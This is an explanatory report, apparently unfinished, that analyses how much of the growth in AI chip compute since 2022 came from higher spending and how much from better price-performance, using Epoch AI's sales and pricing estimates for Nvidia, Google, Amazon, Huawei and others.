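# How much of the growth in AI compute since 2022 came from spending and how much from cheaper computing power

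## The two parts of compute growth and how to separate them

AI compute is the computing power companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are processors built or mainly sold for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Buyers spent more over that time and each dollar bought more computing power, so the question is how much of the growth came from each.

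The split between spending and cheaper computing power matters for future growth because the two have different limits. Spending can rise only while someone has the money or can raise it. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Their capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included an estimate in June 2026 that the five companies' combined cash capex was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. A company whose capex exceeds its operating cash flow has to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing it.

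Price-performance, the peak computing power that a dollar of chip price buys, depends on chip design, manufacturing and sellers' margins. A change in margins can change it even when the chip stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make. It would sell for $32,000 at a gross margin of 80% and $25,600 at 75%, so this five-percentage-point cut in the margin would raise price-performance by a quarter.

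Suppose the computing power sold each year has been quadrupling and budgets stop growing tomorrow. Sales of computing power would level off if higher spending had supplied all of the past growth, but would keep quadrupling if better value had supplied all of it. The historical sales curve would look the same in both cases.

### Units and the identity

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a chip can do each second. This rate depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but faster to process, and halving the bits usually doubles a chip's peak rate. Two chips' rates are therefore comparable only if they are for the same number format or are corrected for the difference.

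Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Total Processing Performance (TPP) instead adjusts for number format by multiplying peak operations per second by the bit width. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 1.6 × 10^16 in either format. Both units are calculated from chip specifications, but performance in use also depends on memory, links to other chips and software.

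Call the computing power of the chips sold in a given quarter or year the additions. Then

additions = dollars spent × price-performance

and this holds by construction. Epoch AI computes price-performance for a quarter as the sum of TPP × units over all chip types, divided by the sum of price × units. The lower sum is the money spent and the upper one is the additions, so multiplying the ratio by the money gives the additions back. It follows that growth factors multiply: if dollars grow by a factor *d* and price-performance by a factor *p*, additions grow by *d* × *p*.

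The price-performance in this identity is purchase-weighted, meaning that each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. In a hypothetical market where buyers spend $80 billion on a chip that delivers 1 unit of computing power per dollar and $20 billion on a chip that delivers 4, the average is 1.6 units per dollar. If buyers split the same $100 billion 60 to 40 the next year, the average rises 38% to 2.2, although neither chip has changed. A shift in spending toward chips that deliver more computing power per dollar therefore counts as better price-performance, just as a new design does.

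### Log shares

Growth factors multiply, but shares, as in "two thirds came from spending", must add up to the whole. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a factor's log share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth factor.

Suppose that in one year compute additions grew by a factor of 4, spending by 2.5 and price-performance by 1.6. The natural logarithms are 1.386, 0.916 and 0.470, so spending's log share of the growth is 0.916 / 1.386, or 66%, and price-performance's is 34%. Equivalently, a fourfold rise is two doublings, with 1.32 from spending and 0.68 from price-performance. Percentage increases don't add up in this way. Spending rose 150% and price-performance 60%, for a total of 210%, while additions rose 300%. The other 90 points come from the extra spending buying the better chips, and there is no arithmetic basis for assigning them to either factor.

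Epoch AI used the same method to break down the growth of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. For leading models since about 2018, it found that hardware speed grew by a factor of 1.41 per year, hardware quantity by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. On a log scale, these account for roughly a quarter, two fifths and a third of the growth. This breakdown can't replace the split between spending and price-performance because it leaves out prices, and a faster chip may also cost more.

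A factor's log share depends on total growth as well as on the factor itself, so the same 1.6-fold gain in price-performance has a share of 34% in a year when additions quadruple and 26% in a year when they grow sixfold. Shares can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. If dollars grow 2.5-fold and price-performance falls to 0.8 of its old level, additions double, and the shares are 132% for spending and minus 32% for price-performance. Shares also depend on the start and end dates, since chips arrive in generations. Epoch AI found price-performance nearly flat until mid-2024, followed by a jump as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the latest sales figures, Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown in additions but calls it statistically insignificant and possibly a lull between generations.

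The most serious limitation of a log share is that it does not show what caused the growth. Cheaper computing power makes more uses of AI worth paying for, so some of the extra spending may have happened because each dollar bought more. In that case, a stall in price-performance would also slow spending, and the 34% in the example would understate the effect of better chips. The effect can also run the other way if buyers with a fixed need for compute spend less when it gets cheaper. Sales and price data alone cannot show which effect has been larger.

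### Additions and the installed stock

The installed stock is the computing power of all chips in place at a given date. It is a sum over past years:

stock in year *t* = Σ (additions in year *s*) × (share of those chips still in place after *t* − *s* years), for all *s* up to *t*

Estimating the share of chips still working requires assuming how long they last. In its estimate of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI assumed a mean lifetime of 5 years with a standard deviation of 1.5. The evidence for this is loose. One group followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found a mean time between failures of 2.9 years. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, which implies a mean time between failures of about 9 years. Epoch AI chose 5 years as a midpoint. When it tried means of 3 and 9 years, the estimated growth rate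 stayed at 2.3-fold a year.

Assumptions about chip lifetimes matter little here because compute is growing so fast. When the compute added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, the chips bought five years ago provide about 1% as much compute as this year's, so it hardly matters whether they still run. If growth slowed to 1.2-fold a year, they would provide 40% as much, and assumptions about lifetimes would matter much more.

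The stock of compute responds late to any change in spending or price-performance. The invented figures below start with a stock of 1 unit and assume that nothing wears out. For three years, spending grows 2.5-fold and price-performance 1.6-fold. From year 4, spending stays flat while price-performance keeps improving.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
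| Additions | 3 | 12 | 48 | 76.8 | 122.9 | 196.6 |
| Stock at year's end | 4 | 16 | 64 | 140.8 | 263.7 | 460.3 |
| Growth of the stock | ×4 | ×4 | ×4 | ×2.2 | ×1.87 | ×1.75 |

When the budget freezes in year 4, annual growth in additions drops immediately from 4-fold to 1.6-fold. The stock still more than doubles that year, because the frozen budget buys more computing power than the entire existing stock, and two years later the stock is still growing more than 1.6-fold a year. If price-performance had stalled in year 4 while budgets kept rising, growth in additions would have fallen to 2.5-fold and the stock would have grown 2.9-fold that year.

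Additions and the stock grow at the same rate when growth is steady, but growth has not been steady since 2022, so confusing the two leads to errors. Epoch AI described its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 as growth in total available capacity, but the trend line behind it is fitted to quarterly sales. The estimate therefore measures growth in additions, and it averages the surge of 2023 with the slower years after it. The identity also applies directly only to additions, because the stock mixes chips from several years, each bought at the price-performance of its own year.

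### Choices that change the answer

Published figures disagree partly because they count different things. The price of a chip leaves out the rest of the server, the network, the building and the power supply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an H100 server with eight GPUs costs about 38% more than the GPUs alone. If that mark-up stayed constant, it would not affect growth rates, but the other components may not get cheaper as fast as the chips do. If chips make up 60% of a data centre's cost and their price-performance improves 1.6-fold, while everything else costs the same per unit of computing power, the price-performance of the whole data centre improves only 1.29-fold.

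The boundary also affects measured spending. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, counts $153 billion of spending on AI servers and storage in 2024 and slightly more than double that, $318 billion, in 2025. The quarterly chip purchases in Epoch AI's price-performance data rose about 63%, from about $120 billion to $196 billion. Differences in coverage and pricing probably explain part of the gap. Epoch AI values the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is well below what an outside customer would pay. It acknowledges that this makes the chips' price-performance look better.

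Inflation matters less. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023 in real terms (constant 2025 dollars), against 45% in nominal dollars. Adjusting for inflation raises growth in price-performance and lowers growth in spending by the same factor, so total compute growth doesn't change. Combining nominal capex with real price-performance counts inflation twice and overstates the compute added.

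The choice of performance measure can matter much more. For most chips, H100e and TPP give similar ratios because peak rates scale with bit width, but neither accounts for memory or communication between chips. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for both, and its *AI chips* reports that by this index the world's capacity to run agentic AI (models that work through tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Spending is the same under either measure, so the whole difference goes to growth in price-performance, which is 1.8 times higher on the index.

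The number of chips sold differs from the number running. Epoch AI aims to count chips delivered and ready for installation, which may not yet be online, and does not subtract retired chips. In its separate estimate for Nvidia, Epoch AI assumed three months between sale and first use, and found that assuming one month or six gave almost the same growth rate. The delay has a larger effect on the estimated amount of compute in use. When the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay means that about a fifth of the chips sold to date are not yet running.

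### FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar

Price-performance is a rate per dollar, FLOP/s per dollar, fixed on the day of purchase. The number of operations that a dollar ends up buying depends also on what the owner does with the chip:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s per dollar × seconds in use × average fraction of peak speed achieved

A chip that costs $25,000 and does 2 × 10^15 operations per second at peak has a price-performance of 8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Over four years at half its peak speed, it delivers about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Over six years at that speed, it would deliver 7.6 × 10^18, about 50% more, although its price-performance is the same. Including the cost of electricity and the chip's share of the building would lower both per-dollar totals.

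How long chips stay in use is disputed. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is between 3 and 6 years, a range wide enough to change the FLOP per dollar a chip delivers over its life by a factor of two. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of writing off their chips too slowly and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated, citing among other things the software advances that come with new chips. If Burry is right, each operation costs more than the companies' accounts imply, but the amount of computing power they added and the price they paid for it are unchanged.

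The distinction matters for two well-known forecasts, because a training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a stock of chips supplies FLOP/s. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra asked in which year an AI project might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she needed forecasts of compute prices, willingness to spend on a single training run, and algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model of AI takeoff concerns how quickly AI would go from automating part of human cognitive work to automating all of it. He needed a projection of compute over time because in his model compute governs both how capable an AI developers can train and how many copies of it they can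 run.

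## Estimates from chip sales: how fast the installed stock grew

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has shipped, and most of its rivals disclose less. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its chip-sales database, therefore estimates chip numbers from revenue where possible and otherwise relies on company statements and analysts' reports.

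### From Nvidia's revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing hardware, excluding networking (the cables and switches that connect the chips). This compute revenue grew 3.4-fold from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 (roughly February 2022 to January 2023) to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024, then 2.6-fold to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. It reached $111.0 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, up to October 2025. Nvidia did not separate compute from networking in fiscal 2023, so Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75% of data-centre revenue that year. Compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services, but these brought in only about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024.

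Epoch AI then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors on earnings calls. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from its Blackwell chips for the quarter ending January 2025, and said they made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. In other quarters the split relies more on judgement. Epoch AI groups the H200 with the H100, which has the same computing speed but less memory, and sets sales of a minor chip, the L40, to zero.

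Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing each model's revenue by its average selling price. Nvidia publishes no price list and sells some chips inside complete servers, so Epoch AI uses a range of prices for each model. It then converts the chip counts to H100e. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s, an upgraded Blackwell chip, in the third quarter of 2025. Each counts as 2.53 H100e, so they added 1.37 million H100e.

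Dividing the revenue correctly among chip models matters because a dollar buys much more computing power with some chips than with others. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. At the prices in the January data, $1 billion of sales represents about 83,000 H20s (12,500 H100e) or about 23,000 B300s (59,000 H100e). Assigning revenue to the wrong model can therefore change the estimated computing power nearly fivefold, even if the revenue figure is right.

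Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match the calendar's, so Epoch AI assumes that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter and reassigns them to calendar quarters. This blurs sudden changes, such as the launch of a new chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a good check on these results when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, and Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed Blackwell prices that were too high. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100e, Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million H100e and Epoch AI's to 10.7 million, a gap of about 8% in total computing power.

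The match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. Higher prices mean fewer chips for the same revenue, so the change moved the model's Hopper count toward the figure Epoch AI was checking it against.

### Google, Amazon, Huawei and the rest

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Epoch AI first estimates what Google pays Broadcom in total. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70% of that revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion.

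Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then assuming that Broadcom earns a gross margin of about 60%. At that margin, a TPU that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Both the costs and the margin are uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate for the price of a TPU v7 is $12,000, but one semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

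One of Epoch AI's methods for estimating Google's 2025 TPU spending scaled up the 2024 figure by about 75%, the growth in Google's total capex. The other methods used analysts' estimates of Google's share of Broadcom's revenue. Because capex growth is one of the inputs, agreement between TPU sales and Google's capex would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent sources.

Epoch AI has less confidence in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips than in those for any other designer's chips. Amazon said in February 2026 that "1.4 million chips" of its Trainium2 model had "landed", which could mean that they had been delivered or were already running. Epoch AI treats this figure as the total at the end of 2025 and spreads it over earlier quarters using a production chart from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The estimates leave out the newer Trainium3 for lack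 of evidence.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the leading Chinese-designed accelerators, and relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. Estimates of 2025 output of the Ascend 910C range from about 300,000 chips (Bloomberg) to 653,000 (SemiAnalysis), while the US Commerce Department put all Ascend production at 200,000. Epoch AI chose about 600,000 for the 910C, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate, because that estimate was the most detailed. Epoch AI's January data divides each year's Ascend total equally among the four quarters, so the quarterly figures do not measure growth within a year.

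These weaker estimates have a limited effect on the total because the chips they cover are a small part of it. In the January data, Nvidia supplied 61% of the computing power in the third quarter of 2025, Google 20%, Amazon 10%, AMD 5% and Huawei 3%. Epoch AI estimates AMD's sales from revenue, much as it does Nvidia's, and has since added the small Chinese designer Cambricon to its data. It thinks the chips it doesn't track, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

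### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI's published growth rates range from 2.3-fold to sixfold a year. They cover different chips and periods, and some are for the installed stock while others are for additions to it.

| Published | Chips covered | Quantity measured | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia | Installed stock, less retired chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3× |
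| January 2026 | All tracked designers | Quarterly additions | 2022–2025 | 3.3× |
| May 2026 | All tracked designers | Stock, with no retirements | 2025 | About 3× |
| October 2026 | All tracked designers | Quarterly additions | 2023 | About 6× |
| October 2026 | All tracked designers | Quarterly additions | Since 2024 | About 2.5× |

The February 2025 figure is an average over almost six years. In Epoch AI's series, the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips rose about 150-fold between early 2019 and late 2024, from 2.6 × 10^19 to 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It grew only 1.7-fold during 2023, then 2.7-fold during 2024. The boom in sales was slow to speed up this growth because Nvidia's customers already had so many of the older A100 and related chips.

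The January and October 2026 figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages 3.35-fold a year, almost exactly the January estimate. The slowdown was already visible in the January data, where sales rose from 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.89 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6-fold a year. A single exponential trend fitted to the whole period could not show it.

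The last quarter in the January data, the fourth of 2025, includes Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October. Fitting the same kind of trend gives growth of about 3.9-fold a year without that quarter and 3.4-fold with it, which is close to the published 3.3. Epoch AI may therefore have included the incomplete quarter in its fit, which would make growth look slower than it was.

The second feature makes growth look faster because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because it put these companies at less than 10% of production at that point, but in its January table they account for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, total recorded sales grew 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.7-fold for Nvidia and Google, which the data covers throughout. The estimate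 of 2.5-fold growth since 2024 avoids most of this problem because all the main designers are in the data by then.

The installed stock has recently grown faster than annual additions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100e, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. Most of the computing power sold before 2025 had been sold in 2024, so the stock was still small relative to the new chips arriving.

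Growth in a single quarter can differ greatly from the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful TPU models. Google tends to stop buying one TPU model as it starts buying the next, so such jumps are to be expected. A year earlier, according to the January data, Google bought about 780,000 TPUs with a combined 0.8 million H100e. Computing power thus grew about 2.5-fold over the year, while the number of chips barely changed.

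The v7's peak 8-bit rate is 2.5 times that of the v6e, the model that dominated Google's purchases in 2025, but Epoch AI's median price for the v7 is almost three times as high. By these figures, a dollar spent on the v7 buys less peak 8-bit performance than a dollar spent on the v6e.

Nvidia's sales are uneven for similar reasons. The possible lull in additions falls before Nvidia recorded any revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recognised none by its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026, although it has since started shipping the chips.

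### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for most chips. The upper bound is usually about twice the lower, though the intervals for Nvidia are narrower. In the January data, the interval for H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 676,000 to 930,000 chips, with a median of 791,000. The interval for TPU v7 sales in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 24,000 to 78,000. The January table has no intervals for Trainium.

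An error in the level of sales doesn't necessarily cause an error in the growth rate. If Epoch AI's H100 price is 20% too high in every quarter, its H100 counts are too low by a constant proportion, and their growth is unaffected. Errors distort growth only if they change over time, for example if Epoch AI misjudged when buyers switched from Hopper to Blackwell.

Epoch AI calculated the 90% interval on the January growth estimate, 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, from the scatter of quarterly sales around the fitted trend. This method treats each quarter's estimate as exact, so the interval doesn't cover errors of this kind.

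Missing data makes the early growth of the stock especially hard to measure. Epoch AI's sales data starts in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for everyone else. A running total that starts from zero in 2022 grows very quickly at first because it leaves out the chips already in use. In the January data, cumulative sales grew 5.6-fold during 2023, while the older Nvidia series, which includes chips sold before 2022, shows the stock growing only 1.7-fold. Part of the difference arises because the older series allows for delays between sale and use, and part because it includes the earlier chips. Nvidia's stock at the end of 2021 was equal to almost 40% of its stock a year later but only about 8% of its stock at the end of 2024, so the omission hardly affects the total by 2025.

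Chips also take time to go from sale to use. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter and about 12 million if it took two, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. The delay could be longer elsewhere, because Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chips, before they reach a data centre.

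A constant delay before chips are put to use does not affect the growth rate of compute in use, but a shrinking delay temporarily raises it. If the typical delay had fallen from one quarter to almost nothing by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e would have been in use instead of 16 million, a one-time gain of 25% with no extra sales.

Sales have grown so fast that retirements have had little effect on the installed stock so far. In the January data, chips sold in 2022 total about 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Scrapping every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 would have reduced the total by only about 8%. Retirements are visible in the older Nvidia series, where the computing power of the Volta generation, introduced in 2017, fell by about a quarter between late 2021 and late 2023. Volta was by then such a small part of the total that this decline had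 little effect.

### How revisions change the record

The past figures also change as new evidence arrives, and Trainium2 is the clearest case. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. They started from the roughly 1.3 million chips at two data-centre campuses that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic, and assumed that these were about half of the total. Epoch AI's January table used their central estimate of 2.5 million, with a note that the researchers were "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million. The following month Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million, so the two campuses had held a much larger share of its chips than the researchers thought.

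The revision also changed the timing of Amazon's spending. The January table lists Amazon as buying 125,000 Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024, although the chip became available only late that year. At $4,000 each, this put first-quarter spending at $0.5 billion. In Epoch AI's August 2026 table, spending rises from $0.06 billion in the first quarter to $0.78 billion in the fourth. The August figures, unlike the January ones, are in 2025 prices, but inflation explains almost none of the gap.

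Spending on Trainium2 rises 4.6-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025 in the January data, and about 22-fold in the August data. Replacing the January Trainium2 figures with the August ones lowers total additions across the whole market by about 8% in the first quarter of 2024 and 5% in the third quarter of 2025, so market growth between those quarters rises only from 2.6-fold to 2.7-fold a year.

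A revision to the price of the H100 had the opposite pattern. The January table values every H100 at $25,000, whatever the year of sale. The August table uses $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025. Both tables have the same number of chips, so estimated computing power doesn't change, but estimated H100 spending is 20% higher for 2023 and only 4% higher for 2025 in the August table. The August prices therefore lower the estimated growth in spending on the chip and raise the estimated growth in its price-performance by the same factor.

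## Evidence from chip prices and specifications

A chip's price-performance is its performance divided by its price, but estimating a trend also requires deciding which chips to include and how to weight them. One method fits a line through chips by release date, counting each chip once, and so tracks what sellers offered. The other takes a purchase-weighted average, which tracks what buyers bought. Only the purchase-weighted average fits the identity for additions, but release-date trends go back much further and so help show whether recent growth is unusual.

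### Trends by release date

In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It merged two existing datasets and left out chips from before 2006 because it could not check their performance figures. Peak 32-bit floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of about 33% a year. This is close to the 2.5-year doubling time that Cotra assumed in 2020.

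The growth rate depended on the sample. Among the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (interval 1.54 to 3.13), or grew about 40% a year. Among the 57 GPUs that had the highest FLOP/s per dollar in some month, it doubled every 2.95 years, or grew about 26% a year. Epoch AI trusted the figure for the whole sample most. It suspected that the machine-learning GPUs seemed to improve faster because laboratories had spent more over time to get the best chips. It also thought a doubling time below 2 years was implausible on this evidence.

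A study of this kind gives a little-used graphics card as much weight as the chip that most AI companies buy. Epoch AI's current series, which tracks leading data-centre hardware by release date, avoids this problem by comparing only the top chips. Epoch AI takes one-eighth of the launch price of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, as the price of each chip, so that price includes a share of the rest of the server. It then converts the prices to October 2022 dollars with a producer price index for the data industry.

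Server prices include any rise in the cost of the parts around the chip, which chip prices leave out. The choice of price index alone could also produce a gap of a few percentage points between the two series' real growth rates, because Epoch AI adjusts its purchase-weighted series with consumer prices, which don't necessarily move in step with prices in the data industry.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is annual growth of about 80% in performance, 21% in price and 49% in performance per dollar.

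This is much faster than the 33% a year in the 2022 study. Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's use of TPP, which includes fast arithmetic on numbers with few bits, while the 32-bit measure does not. Another part may come from the choice of chips, since the result of comparing two chips depends on which two are chosen.

### Averages weighted by purchases

Epoch AI's purchase-weighted series covers 24 chips from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. On average, one 2025 dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter and about 1.4 × 10^12 in the last. (A bit-operation is an operation multiplied by the bit width, as in TPP.) The fitted trend is the 49% a year given earlier, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the quarters at random and refitting the trend. Like the interval on the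 sales trend, it does not account for errors in the underlying estimates.

Price-performance improved unevenly over these three years, growing only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

Pricing explains much of the flat period. In early 2023 buyers were moving from Nvidia's A100 to the H100, which was much faster but also much more expensive, so it gave only about 27% more performance per dollar. A mixed group of other chips, including most of Google's TPUs, gave more performance per dollar than the H100, but its share of spending fell from 31% in the first quarter of 2023 to 13% in the fourth.

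The next change of generation was much better for buyers. In late 2024 the GB200, Nvidia's first Blackwell product to sell in volume, gave about 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later.

Almost all of the 91% gain in 2025 came from changes in which chips people bought. If buyers had split their 2025 spending among the chips in Epoch AI's table in the same proportions as in 2024, the average would have risen only about 9%. Engineering produced the better chips, but the timing of the gain depended on how quickly Nvidia could supply Blackwell chips and how quickly buyers switched to them.

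By the end of 2025, this switch could raise computing power per dollar only slightly further. The average dollar bought about 2.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price, almost exactly what a dollar spent on a GB300 bought, and the average rose only 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters. Moving all the remaining GB200 spending to the GB300 would have raised the average by about 6% more. The 49% trend could therefore continue into 2026 only with a new generation of chips, lower prices or a larger share of spending on cheaper custom chips.

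### The H100 against the GB300

The H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and sold for about $26,000 in 2025, which gives about 7.7 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 chip with a central processor. Each B300 has 2.53 times the H100's 8-bit rate. Its price was about $43,000, according to Epoch AI's January sales data. The B300 therefore provides about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, or 1.53 times the H100's figure.

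In Epoch AI's purchase-weighted table, however, the GB300 has 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. Using the same prices, this implies that the GB300's TPP is about 3.8 times the H100's, about 50% more than its 8-bit rate suggests. The likely cause is that the GB300 can do about three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual twice as many, and its TPP is based on the higher total. Only companies that can run their models on 4-bit numbers benefit from the extra speed.

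The choice of performance rate for the GB300 affects the whole series because the chip accounted for more than half of spending by the end of 2025. If it were counted at its 8-bit rate, price-performance would have risen 68% in 2025 instead of 91%, and the trend since 2023 would be about 40% a year instead of 49%.

The sales estimates support this explanation. Spending on chips rose about 63% in 2025. Multiplying that by the 91% gain in price-performance implies that additions grew 3.1-fold, but Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, which uses 8-bit rates, grew only 2.7-fold. The lower gain of 68% gives 2.7-fold, matching the count. The 49% trend should therefore be compared with additions measured in TPP. Comparing it with growth in H100-equivalents would attribute to price-performance some computing power that count does not include, and would understate the contribution of spending.

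### Influences on price other than engineering

Epoch AI attributes the higher performance per dollar of some custom chips to Nvidia's relatively high margin. At the late-2025 prices in its table, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300.

Much of this advantage would disappear if Nvidia charged less. At the 60% margin that Epoch AI assumes for Broadcom, the B200 would sell for $16,000 instead of $32,000 and score about 4.1 on the same scale, close to Trainium2 but still behind the TPU v6e.

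Pricing Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay for them explains only a small part of the growth in the market average. In 2025 the TPU v6e and Trainium2 accounted for about 7% of the spending in the series and about 18% of the TPP, up from about 2% and 8% in 2024. Doubling both chips' prices, as a rough stand-in for what an outside customer might pay, lowers the 2025 average by about 6% and reduces that year's gain from 91% to 82%.

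China-only chips lower the average TPP per dollar. A dollar spent on the H20 bought less than a third as much TPP as a dollar spent on an H100. In the first quarter of 2025, the H20 accounted for over 10% of spending but only about 2% of the TPP. By the fourth quarter it had dropped out of the data. If the H20 were excluded from both years, the gain in TPP per dollar between 2024 and 2025 would have been about 82%, so some of the measured improvement came from the end of H20 sales rather than from better chips.

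The falling price of the H100 also raised the average. The chip's performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose 25% from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. More than half of that gain came from price cuts and the rest from inflation. Epoch AI uses a single price for every other chip, so its series would miss any gain if Nvidia cut Blackwell prices during 2025.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding by Venkat Somala from May 2026 that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips. Suppose a chip costs $6,400 to make and sells for $32,000, and memory is 65% of its cost. If memory gets 30% more expensive, the chip's cost rises by about 20%, or $1,250. If the seller keeps its 80% margin, the price also rises by about 20%, and price-performance falls by about 16%. If the seller passes on only the extra $1,250, the price rises by about 4%.

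Memory's share of costs can also rise because designers put more memory on each chip. Extra memory makes a chip more expensive without increasing its peak operations, so TPP per dollar falls even if the chip does more useful work. The purchase-weighted series ends in 2025, so it can't show how much either effect mattered in 2026.

### Peak operations and delivered work

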